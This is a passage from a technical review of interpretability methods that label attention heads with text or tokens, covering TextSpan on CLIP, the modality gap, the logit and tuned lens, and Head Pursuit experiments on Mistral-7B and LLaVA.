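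Without step 6, the algorithm would subtract along the original vector (0.8, 0.6) and turn the leftover output (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64), which puts some red back. Cleaning the candidates prevents this error but makes the label wrong.

A richer pool of sentences would help. If the pool had contained "square" as (0, 1), that sentence would have scored 1 in the second round, compared with 0.36 for the remainder of "red square". The order in which sentences are chosen also matters. If "red square" had been chosen first, the remainder of "red" would have been (0.36, −0.48), which means something like "red and not square".

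Two natural checks would miss the error. The first is to measure how well the chosen directions reproduce the outputs, but "red" and "red square" span the same plane as "red" and "square", so they reproduce the outputs equally well. The second, which Gandelsman and colleagues use, is to look at the images whose outputs have the highest dot product with the sentence's original vector. In the toy head, the direction that the algorithm added ranks the red square (2, 1) and the non-red square (−2, 1) equally, but the original "red square" vector ranks the red square first, with a dot product of 2.2, so the label seems correct.

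A later label is safer to read as "this sentence, apart from whatever it shares with the sentences above it". In a real head, this matters more with each choice. By the sixtieth, the algorithm has removed 59 directions from a 64-dimensional space, so what remains of any sentence lies in the other five dimensions. The first few labels are therefore by far the most trustworthy.

### The labels it finds in ViT-L/14

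Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool of sentences by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general characteristics of photographs. They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 sentences. The additions make the labels for colour and letter heads more detailed, but also make the vocabulary partly dependent on the heads.

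TextSpan was applied to the 16 heads in each of the last four layers, producing a list of text descriptions for each head. Some lists are very uniform. The list for one head in layer 21 describes photographs taken in the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. The list for a head in layer 22 includes a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere, and another head's list includes the letters V, F, D, T and X.

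People chose the short names for these heads, such as "geo-locations" and "shapes", by reading the lists. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan does not assign such names, and proposes a consistency score for the ones people assign. Readers can summarise the same list differently. For head 11 of layer 22, the top five labels are charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop, high-contrast black and white, and red. Gandelsman and colleagues name this head "colors", while Basile and colleagues describe it as a head for shades of grey, which fits four of the five labels better.

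Head 10 of layer 23 is a similar case. Some of its labels describe how many things are in an image, such as "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people". Others refer to numbers themselves, such as "An image of the number 3" and "The number fifteen". Gandelsman and colleagues call it a counting head, a name that leaves out the second group. Basile and colleagues call it a head for numbers and report that it is highly active on MNIST and SVHN, two datasets of pictures of digits, where there is little to count.

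Other heads have top labels too varied to fit under one name. The top labels of one head in layer 20 are Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and "Serendipitous discovery". Another head in that layer has labels for a bowl, a bottle and a laptop, along with "Nostalgic pathways" and "Reflective ocean view".

Gandelsman and colleagues also checked which parts of a picture a label's coefficient comes from. They took the dot product of each image patch's share of a head's contribution with a sentence's embedding, which can be shown as a heatmap. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the label with the largest coefficient in one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and that coefficient came from the patches showing the tower. This is good evidence for that label on that picture, but few examples have been published.

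A larger test summed each patch's contributions over all heads and used the resulting heatmap for a class name to separate the object from its background. On 4,276 pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, while the best of six earlier methods reached 70.3%. The result supports using text directions on parts of the image representation, but it doesn't test the labels of any single head.

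### What sixty sentences reproduce

To measure how much the labels capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of every head in the last four layers with its projection onto that head's chosen sentences. At the same time, they replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs and all earlier attention layers with their averages. With 60 sentences per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Replacing only the MLP contributions with their averages lowered accuracy to 74.12%, so restricting the heads to their sentences probably lowered it by less than another 1.5 percentage points.

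The result is less impressive than it looks because the head's output space has only 64 dimensions, and 60 directions nearly fill it. Sixty random directions inside that space would capture on average 60/64 of the variance, or about 94%, while ten would capture only about 16%. Random directions do this well because of step 2. Without it, 60 random vectors in the full 768-dimensional space would capture about 8%.

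Small bases are therefore the better test. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the sentences with two other pools of the same size, the 3,498 most common English words and 3,498 random vectors. The sentences gave higher accuracy than either pool at every basis size they tried, from 10 to 60. Ten directions per head are too few to succeed merely by filling the space, so the sentences' directions must align better with the heads' useful variation than those of the words or random vectors.

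The comparison with common words is more informative than the one with random vectors. Random vectors are spread evenly over all directions, while the vectors of real text are concentrated in some of them, so a text pool might do better than random vectors for that reason alone. Common words share this advantage, but the sentences still did better than common words. The content of the pool therefore matters, at least for classification accuracy.

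A fourth pool contained 28,767 sentences that ChatGPT wrote to describe individual ImageNet classes. With fewer than 60 sentences per head, this pool gave higher accuracy than the general pool, but at 60 the two were about equal. Part of this lead is unsurprising, since the test also used ImageNet classes and the pool was eight times larger.

None of these comparisons tests the individual labels, because a wrong label can help to span exactly the right space, as "red square" does.

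### Removing the location heads

One experiment uses the labels to try to reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues, and a good fit alone wouldn't guarantee that this works. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often misclassify a landbird over water. If the location labels are right, removing the heads with those labels should reduce these mistakes.

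Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan lists to mark by hand the heads associated with geographical or other locations, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. They did this in three sizes of CLIP and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

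| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds over water, rose by 25.2 points. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy hardly changed in the two groups where the background matches the bird, going from 93.1% to 92.1% for waterbirds over water and from 94.8% to 94.9% for landbirds over land. This is roughly what we would expect if the removed heads supplied the background cue.

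The effect varies a good deal with the model. In ViT-H/14, the largest of the three, the worst group gained only about six points, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, presumably because the cue had been helping there. The best random removal raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by ten points without using labels, so such a gain doesn't by itself prove that someone has found the right heads.

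The experiment supports the labels at the level of whole heads. Heads labelled "Cyprus" and "Seoul" would both have gone into the location group, so swapping their labels would not have changed the result.

### Heads without a clear role

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for the heads whose listed sentences don't make sense together. Some heads may not correspond to a coherent property. The pool may lack sentences that describe what they do. Or some heads may have a coherent role only when their outputs are added together.

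If a head is unclear because the pool lacks a fitting sentence, a larger pool may help. The class-specific sentences improved accuracy at small basis sizes, which shows that the vocabulary limits the method, but not that the unclear heads became any clearer. If a head is unclear because it shares its role with other heads, they need to be analysed as a group. Neither remedy will help if the head has no coherent property.

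The "red square" example also raises the possibility that the head is coherent but the list isn't. After the first choice, each sentence is chosen based on what is left of its vector, so a sentence about the letter K may be chosen for a remainder unrelated to letters.

A head's principal components also depend on the choice of images. Basile and colleagues compared each head's components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image collections. Heads in the early layers had almost the same components on every collection. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers, which TextSpan labels, only a few heads stood out as similar for each dataset. Specialised heads were more stable. A head for seasons, for instance, stood out as similar on several collections that contain scenery, including satellite images. But the grey head, though specialised, had very different components on a collection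 of greyscale drawings, probably because pictures that are all grey don't vary in how grey they are. Gentile and colleagues cite this dependence on data as a reason to label a head's weights instead.

### The gap between images and texts

Although CLIP compares images and texts in one space, it doesn't mix them there. The vectors of images form one cluster and the vectors of texts another, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives the usual measure, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

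$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\!\left(x_I^{(i)}\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\!\left(x_T^{(i)}\right) \right\|$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the main candidates. Some researchers think the gap arises because the two encoders place their outputs in separate narrow cones even before training, and the training objective makes it hard to bring the cones together. Others found in experiments that neither the starting point nor differences in the data explain the gap.

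In TextSpan, a constant offset on the image side of the gap has no effect, because a candidate's score is a variance, but an offset on the text side can change the scores. Every sentence vector is the average text vector plus a part specific to that sentence, so if the head's outputs vary along the average text vector, that variation enters every candidate's score regardless of the sentence's meaning. Once the algorithm has chosen the first sentence, removing its direction takes much of the shared part out of the other candidates. The gap therefore affects the first label most, although that label is otherwise the most trustworthy.

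TextSpan doesn't correct for this, but Gentile and colleagues do when they compare directions with text. The simplest correction shifts the two averages together, but evidence from whole images suggests that this doesn't reliably improve the match between pictures and sentences. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites work in which reducing the gap consistently improved performance. But in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), shifting the averages together steadily shrank the gap on ten classification datasets, yet accuracy eventually fell. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) also reports inconsistent effects.

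One reason may be that image and text vectors differ in more than their averages. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that they also differ in how they spread around those averages and in which vectors are neighbours. A direction along which sentences differ strongly, such as "red" against "blue", may therefore not quite match the direction along which red and blue pictures differ, even once the averages match.

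The wording of a sentence is a separate source of error. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* shows CLIP switching between "dog" and "frog" for the same photograph when the caption template is reworded without changing its meaning. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* links such failures partly to training in which a model can succeed by treating a caption as an unordered bag of words. TextSpan's pool mixes "Photo taken in", "Picture taken in" and "Image snapped in", so the place named in a location head's top label may depend partly on the template. Rerunning TextSpan on a reworded pool would show how much, and would take little compute.

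### Labelling principal components

TextSpan takes its directions from the sentences. The alternative is to find the directions first by principal component analysis and then look for sentences that match them. Basile and colleagues compared the two approaches on the last four layers of ViT-L/14, using the same pool of sentences. For each head, they approximated the first principal component with five sentences, using orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of the TextSpan algorithm that works on a single vector. They then compared these sentences with the first five that TextSpan chose.

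Their agreement score measures how far the similarity between the two lists is from the average similarity between TextSpan's list and the whole pool, in standard deviations. The score was close to 5 for the letter-reading head in layer 22, where both methods returned very similar descriptions. It was much lower for a head in layer 20 that TextSpan associates with scenery, where the two lists shared only a broad theme.

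Agreement was generally weaker for second components, and some of their labels are odd. For an animal head in layer 23, TextSpan lists a prairie grouse, a penguin, a magnolia, dogs and cats, while the second component's labels are a capacitor, a spiky texture, a wolf, an ant and a spirograph-like shape. Perhaps this component contrasts several kinds of animal in a way that no sentence in the pool describes.

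Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of the specialised role of some heads, while in others the role is spread over several components. But they also found that the first component explains, on average, about half of the variance of heads in early layers and only about a tenth in late ones. Two methods can therefore give a head the same main theme and still leave most of its variation unlabelled.

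They also found that the outputs of late heads form curved sets. They estimated the number of dimensions of each head's outputs in two ways, by counting principal components and with a method that allows for curvature. The two estimates were similar in early layers, but in later layers the count of principal components kept rising while the other estimate fell. Points on the rim of a clock face are a simple example of a curved set, since one number, the angle, specifies each point, but describing them all as combinations of directions takes two directions. A labelled basis for a late head may therefore need more directions than the head's outputs have degrees of freedom.

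Basile and colleagues then used the principal components to find the 5% of heads most relevant to each task, about 19 of the 384 in ViT-L/14, and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy on ten classification datasets was 73%, compared with 70% for the whole model and 33% for the same number of random heads. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 54% for the whole model to 84% for the selected heads. Some heads evidently carry information about the task that the other terms in the sum obscure.

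Their method ResiDual adjusts directions within each component's output. It subtracts the component's average output, expresses the rest in principal components, multiplies each one by a learned weight, and adds everything up again. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, it reached 86% accuracy with ViT-L/14. Training a full linear transformation of the model's final output reached only 75%, although it has about 590,000 trainable parameters and ResiDual has 43,000. Averaged over the ten datasets, the two were nearly equal, at 92% and 91%.

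These results show that single principal components of heads are useful units to turn up or down. They provide little evidence about the labels, because ResiDual learns its weights from classified examples and does not use the descriptions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes this work and follows it with a chapter that uses simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to find specialised heads in models that generate text.

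### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so sentences don't define directions in their output spaces. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, address this by mapping each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They apply the method to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT.

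They first split the model's final representation into contributions $c_i$ from heads and MLPs, with a program that works backwards through the recorded computation until it reaches a nonlinear step. They then train one linear map $f_i$ per contribution, so that the translated contributions add up to something close to CLIP's representation $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same image. Training minimises

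$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\| f_i^T f_i - I \right\|_F$$

The first term rewards agreement with CLIP. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without the second term, a map could stretch a minor direction of a head until it looked like the head's main function. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a map preserves the ranking of vectors by length only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

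Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the translation on DeiT. DeiT was trained to recognise ImageNet classes, so its last layer contains a direction for each class, and TextSpan can use those directions to label the model's heads without CLIP. The researchers treated the resulting top ten class names for each component as correct and compared them with the top ten obtained through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly. The rate fell to 15.5% without the second term of the objective and to 8% with a single map for all components.

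Chance would give about 1%, since there are a thousand classes, and near misses such as "filing cabinet" for "medicine cabinet" count as failures. Even so, more than four in five names differ, while the translated sum agrees well with CLIP (average cosine similarity of about 0.83). The objective constrains the sum, and many different sets of maps could produce nearly the same sum while assigning different content to individual heads. Labels obtained this way are therefore considerably weaker evidence than labels in CLIP itself.

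Balasubramanian and colleagues also found no one-to-one match between components and properties. Several components often encode the same property, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, single components don't respond strongly to any property, but they encode properties well in combination. This partly supports the idea that unclear heads have a role only in combination. Because components and properties don't match one-to-one, Balasubramanian and colleagues score each pair of component and property instead of labelling each component. To score a head for "pattern", they take the space spanned by phrases such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", project both the head's translated contribution and the whole representation onto it, and measure how closely the two projections correlate over a set of images.

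Component rankings based on this score correlated at 0.68 to 0.85 with rankings based on how well each component's similarity to the phrases tracks CLIP's own. The check isn't independent, because both rankings use the same translations. A retrieval example is more persuasive in this respect, because the translations were used only to choose the components, and the pictures were compared in each model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the components with high scores for pattern returned pictures of leopards, and those with high scores for fabric returned other glossy bags.

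Balasubramanian and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds experiment, removing the ten components most associated with location and not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in every model, for example from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. In a CLIP ViT-B/16 it rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, about twice the gain that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained in a model of that size by reading the lists of labels. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a graded score finds relevant heads that a person sorting them by their labels would miss.

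## Labelling head outputs with tokens in language models

A language model's unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token the model can output, so the tokens can serve as labels without a separate text encoder. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, which gives an analyst 50,257 labelled directions in a 1,600-dimensional space without having to write any descriptions. These labels are cruder than those available for CLIP, because many tokens are fragments of words and no single token means something as specific as "photo taken in Paris".

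### The logit lens

At its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with each token's vector to get scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the same step to the residual stream after each layer of GPT-2 and called the technique the logit lens. Some very early layers gave nonsense. Later layers tended to give words of the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses. For example, one early guess at the rest of a word beginning with "aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

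The calculation also works on a single head. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, the head output $h$ gives that token the score

$$\text{score}_t(h) = u_t \cdot h$$

and the tokens with the highest scores serve as labels. In 2021 nostalgebraist took a step in this direction with code that explored the contributions of attention and MLP modules separately.

A list of top tokens is easy to over-interpret because some token always ranks first, whatever the vector. If GPT-2's token vectors pointed in random directions, a random vector in 1,600 dimensions would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the closest one. Token vectors also differ in length, and a longer one gets a higher score at the same angle.

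Labels can also overlap. In the toy head that illustrated TextSpan, suppose "red" and "red square" are single tokens with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For the output (2, 1), the logit lens gives "red square" a score of 2.2 and "red" a score of 2, which counts the output's red component twice.

### Direct logit attribution

Instead of fixing a head and ranking the tokens, an analyst can fix a token and rank the heads. This is direct logit attribution. If the divisor $s$ of the final layer normalisation stays at its recorded value, the logit of token $t$ is, apart from constants,

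$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{s}\left(u_t \cdot x^0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_t \cdot h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} u_t \cdot m\right)$$

where $m$ is the output of an MLP. Each head's term is its direct effect on the logit.

The softmax function depends only on differences between logits, so a head that adds 10 to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities. Comparing a head's effects on two tokens is therefore more informative. Suppose the final logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the one for "London", and one head adds 3 to "Paris" and 2.5 to "London". That head contributes 0.5 of the difference, or a quarter.

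This correctly breaks down one prediction, but "Paris" may be a poor label for the head. A head that raises the logits of all capital cities would get a high score for "Paris" here, and so would a head that copies whatever city the text mentioned earlier.

### Why the readings fail in early layers

An early head's output passes through many layers before it reaches the unembedding matrix, and vectors may not keep the same meaning from layer to layer. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function as GPT-2. The logit lens would then return nonsense, even though no information had been lost.

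Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a layer can easily leave a vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, however, and in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, the readings from GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues attribute such failures partly to "representational drift", meaning a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers.

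Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to convert that layer's vectors into the format of the last layer. Sakarvadia and colleagues extended the idea to single heads in 2023 with Attention Lens, which trains one linear probe per head. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) object that training so many probes takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale to models with billions of parameters.

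Trained probes can also rely on correlations, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can use anything that correlates with that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to show the answer while the model is still computing an unspoken intermediate step. A probe for a single head probably has the same weakness. If a head detects French text, and French text often continues with "de", the probe could learn to label the head "de" even if the head's output doesn't raise that token's logit.

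Some outputs have no token reading because they feed a later component instead of the prediction. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the word ranked low in the readings at the final position until the last few layers. The model must have stored it somewhere in a form that it could copy. Heads that help later heads find the right source are similar, since their outputs serve as part of a query or key.

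### Head Pursuit: choosing the tokens together

Basile and colleagues had already shown that TextSpan is a modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. In Head Pursuit, they apply that algorithm to language models without TextSpan's modifications, using the unembedding matrix as the dictionary. It works as follows:

1. Record the head's output on many prompts, averaged over the positions in each prompt. These vectors $h_i$ are the rows of a matrix $H$. At the start, the remainder $r_i$ of each output is the whole output.
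2. Take the dot product of every token vector $d_j$ with every remainder. Choose the token with the largest total, ignoring signs: $p = \arg\max_j \sum_i |d_j \cdot r_i|$.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the tokens chosen so far by least squares. If the rows of $D_S$ are the chosen token vectors, this finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|H - W D_S\|_F$.
4. Subtract the fitted vectors $W D_S$ from $H$ to get the new remainders.
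5. Return to step 2 until the list is long enough.

The toy head has four outputs, (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The totals are 8 for "red" and 6.4 for "red square", so the algorithm chooses "red" first. This leaves remainders of (0, 1) or (0, −1). "Red" contributes nothing to these, so the algorithm chooses "red square" next and then refits both coefficients.

| Output | "red" on its own | "red" after the refit | "red square" after the refit |
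|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −0.67 | −1.67 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −3.33 | 1.67 |

For the output (2, 1), the coefficient of "red" falls from 2 to 0.67 because "red square" now supplies the other 1.33 units of redness. For (2, −1), it rises to 3.33, although the two outputs are equally red. A coefficient is therefore the amount of a label needed alongside the other labels on the list, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what those labels are.

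Unlike TextSpan, the algorithm leaves every label on its original vector, which makes the labels more accurate and the coefficients harder to read.

### The logit lens as one step on one sample

Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens amounts to one step of matching pursuit on one example. On the output (2, 1) alone, both methods choose "red square", because it scores 2.2 and "red" scores 2. Over all four outputs, the choice changes to "red", because two of the outputs are red or square but not both.

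The later steps remove the double counting. Mallat and Zhang's 1993 matching pursuit subtracts each chosen vector without refitting the earlier ones. On (2, 1), it gives "red square" a coefficient of 2.2 and then "red" a coefficient of 0.24, which leaves a remainder of (0, −0.32). The orthogonal version refits both coefficients and leaves no remainder.

Step 2 differs slightly from the logit lens because it ignores signs, while the logit lens ranks tokens by signed scores. Head Pursuit would give the label "red" to a head that strongly suppresses "red", and only the head's negative coefficients would show the suppression.

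The published algorithm also starts from the raw outputs, without subtracting their average. A vector that the head adds on every prompt can therefore determine the first labels, even if the differences between the head's outputs are unrelated to that vector.

The algorithm also omits TextSpan's projection into the head's output space, so a good fit is harder to get by chance. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a model with 7 billion parameters, 50 random directions would capture only about 1.2% of a head's variation.

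### Token lists for Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues ran the algorithm on heads of Mistral-7B, an open language model, using questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. For comparison, they took the logit lens's top five tokens for each question and listed the five that came up most often.

| Head and its given name | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27, "Politics" | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
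| Layer 24, head 20, "Nationality" | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14, "Months" | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28, "Numbers" | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The logit lens gives repeated entries because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The repeated entries are separate tokens that look the same in print. Once Head Pursuit has selected "American", that token already accounts for most of what "Americans" could explain, so the next selection adds something new.

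The less repetitive list doesn't necessarily describe every output better. From the logit lens's list, a reader might well call the "Politics" head a pandemic head. Perhaps the head is most active on questions about COVID and responds more weakly to other political topics, in which case both lists would be accurate, but for different parts of the head's behaviour. The lists are also chosen examples, so they don't show how many of the model's heads are this easy to name.

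### Inverting the heads for a concept

To search for heads by topic, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to the tokens for one concept, such as the names of countries. They run the algorithm, typically for 50 steps, and rank every head by the share of its variance that those tokens explain. A head can rank first even if the tokens explain little of its variance.

They then multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1 while the model runs. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it removes each head's output and adds its opposite. It can push the model away from a concept, so its effects don't measure how much the unmodified model relies on the heads. Later layers also receive the inverted outputs, so the tests include indirect effects.

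Each experiment compares the selected heads with two baselines. One uses random heads from the same layers, excluding the selected ones, in ten separate draws. The other uses heads chosen with the logit lens, by the average logit they give to the concept's tokens.

In TriviaQA, just over 6% of the answers are names of countries. Basile and colleagues chose the country heads using training questions and tested them on separate ones. Inverting eight country heads, 0.8% of all heads, noticeably lowered scores on country questions, while scores on other questions fell more gradually. Inverting random heads had no significant effect. Inverting heads chosen with the logit lens lowered scores on both kinds of question about equally, so those heads were important for answering questions but not specific to countries.

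Some decline on the other questions is expected even if the label describes the heads exactly, because answering a question about a river or a war often requires knowing which country it concerns.

### Toxic text

Toxic words, unlike countries, don't form a short, complete list, so for this test Basile and colleagues had another language model pick out the offensive words in Mistral-7B's responses. They used those words to find attention heads to invert, then compared how many responses a separate classifier judged toxic with and without the inversion. The prompts came from two datasets designed to provoke harmful text, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET).

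| Dataset | Heads inverted | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

With 32 heads, toxic responses on TET fell by about half. Head Pursuit did better than the logit lens in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the comparison with eight heads on TET, where the logit lens reached 0.81 and Head Pursuit 0.83. That difference is too small to mean much, since the middle half of the random draws in that comparison ranged from 0.92 to 0.98.

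The logit lens performs closer to the method here than on the country questions, possibly because toxicity depends on tone as well as particular words, so any list of tokens describes the relevant heads only roughly. The scores measure only toxicity, so garbled text would count as an improvement. However, damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because inverting the same number of random heads reduced toxicity very little or even increased it.

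### Captions with and without colour

LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a version of Mistral-7B that accepts images as well as text. Basile and colleagues looked for its colour, sentiment and quantity heads and inverted them while the model wrote captions for photographs from Flickr30k. They counted the words for each property and scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people. The results for 16 heads, relative to the unmodified model, were:

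| Property | Words left: Head Pursuit | Words left: logit lens | Words left: random heads | Caption quality: Head Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

One photograph originally had the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." Inverting the colour heads removed "pink" and left the rest unchanged. Multiplying the colour heads by 5 produced "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater." Across the dataset, amplifying 16 heads this way increased the number of colour words by 39% and the number of sentiment words almost fivefold.

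Intervening on heads can change more than their label describes, as the quantity heads show. Inverting them changed a caption about two men holding a large check to "Man holding a check", which loses "large" as well as the number. Amplifying them changed a caption about two women walking dogs to one about three people walking two dogs. The heads evidently influence which number the model states, but the extra number words don't make the caption more accurate.

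The method also works less well in some other models. In Gemma 3 12B, inverting eight colour heads left 33% of the original number of colour words, but inverting 32 left 106%. Inverting 32 random heads left only 27%, because it reduced the quality of the captions to a quarter of its original value. Word counts therefore need to be reported with a measure of caption quality. Basile and colleagues suggest that interventions of this size are too large for models with fewer heads.

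When the list of sentiment words for Gemma 3 included words made of several tokens, the algorithm chose heads that promote single letters. Basile and colleagues therefore had to limit the list to single-token words.

### Choosing and scoring with the same words

The caption test is partly circular, because the same keyword lists apparently select the heads and score the captions. If a head's output extends along the vector for "red", inverting that output lowers the logit of "red" by simple arithmetic. Fewer mentions of "red" would then confirm that the head directly affects that word, but not that it deals with colour as a concept.

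But circularity can't explain the whole result, since the logit lens heads were chosen using the same words. Inverting those heads left 76% of the colour words and didn't reduce the sentiment or quantity words at all, so a head can score highly on a list of words without controlling those words in the output.

For a more direct check in the toxicity experiment, Basile and colleagues kept some of the offensive words out of the selection and counted only those held-out words in the responses.

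| Dataset | Heads inverted | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| TET | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| TET | 16 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| TET | 32 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 |

With 16 or 32 heads, the held-out words, which weren't used in the selection, became much less common. This supports the view that the heads promote a broad kind of language. But with eight heads on RTP, the held-out words didn't become any less common, even though the classifier had found 17% fewer toxic responses. The lead over the logit lens also nearly disappeared on TET with 16 and 32 heads. The test only partly answers the objection, because the held-out words come from the same responses as the words used in the selection, and many of them probably have similar vectors.

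Basile and colleagues selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B using the class names of six image classification datasets as word lists. Seven of the top eight heads were the same for handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and neither set overlapped with the heads for satellite images or textures. Inverting the eight MNIST heads also lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 58% of its original level. Basile and colleagues suggest that these heads recognise numbers, which appear on many signs.

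That can't be the only reason, because satellite categories have nothing to do with numerals, yet 32 heads chosen for either of the two satellite datasets lowered accuracy on traffic signs even further, to 27% and 17%. With 32 random heads, accuracy was typically 88%. Performance on traffic signs may be easy to disrupt in this model, or the larger sets may include heads that are useful for naming any kind of class.

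### A weak signal in an early layer

All these tests favour heads that change the output words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied heads with a different function, near the start of Llama 2-7B. A tokenizer may represent "poor" as one token or split it into "po" and "or", in which case the model has to put the word back together.

Busigin and Pinter artificially split single-token words and ran the model on both versions. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two vectors near the end of the model. This measure tracks behaviour fairly well. In the most successful fifth of splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the least successful fifth.

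The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter replaced the second-layer attention output at "or" in the failed run with the output from the successful run, and the failed run moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. One closed 17% of the gap alone and the other two closed 7% together, but all three closed 39%, so the heads act jointly.

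These three heads write only weakly along the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the layer's other heads. Even so, how much they write in that direction predicts how well the model rebuilds the word, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

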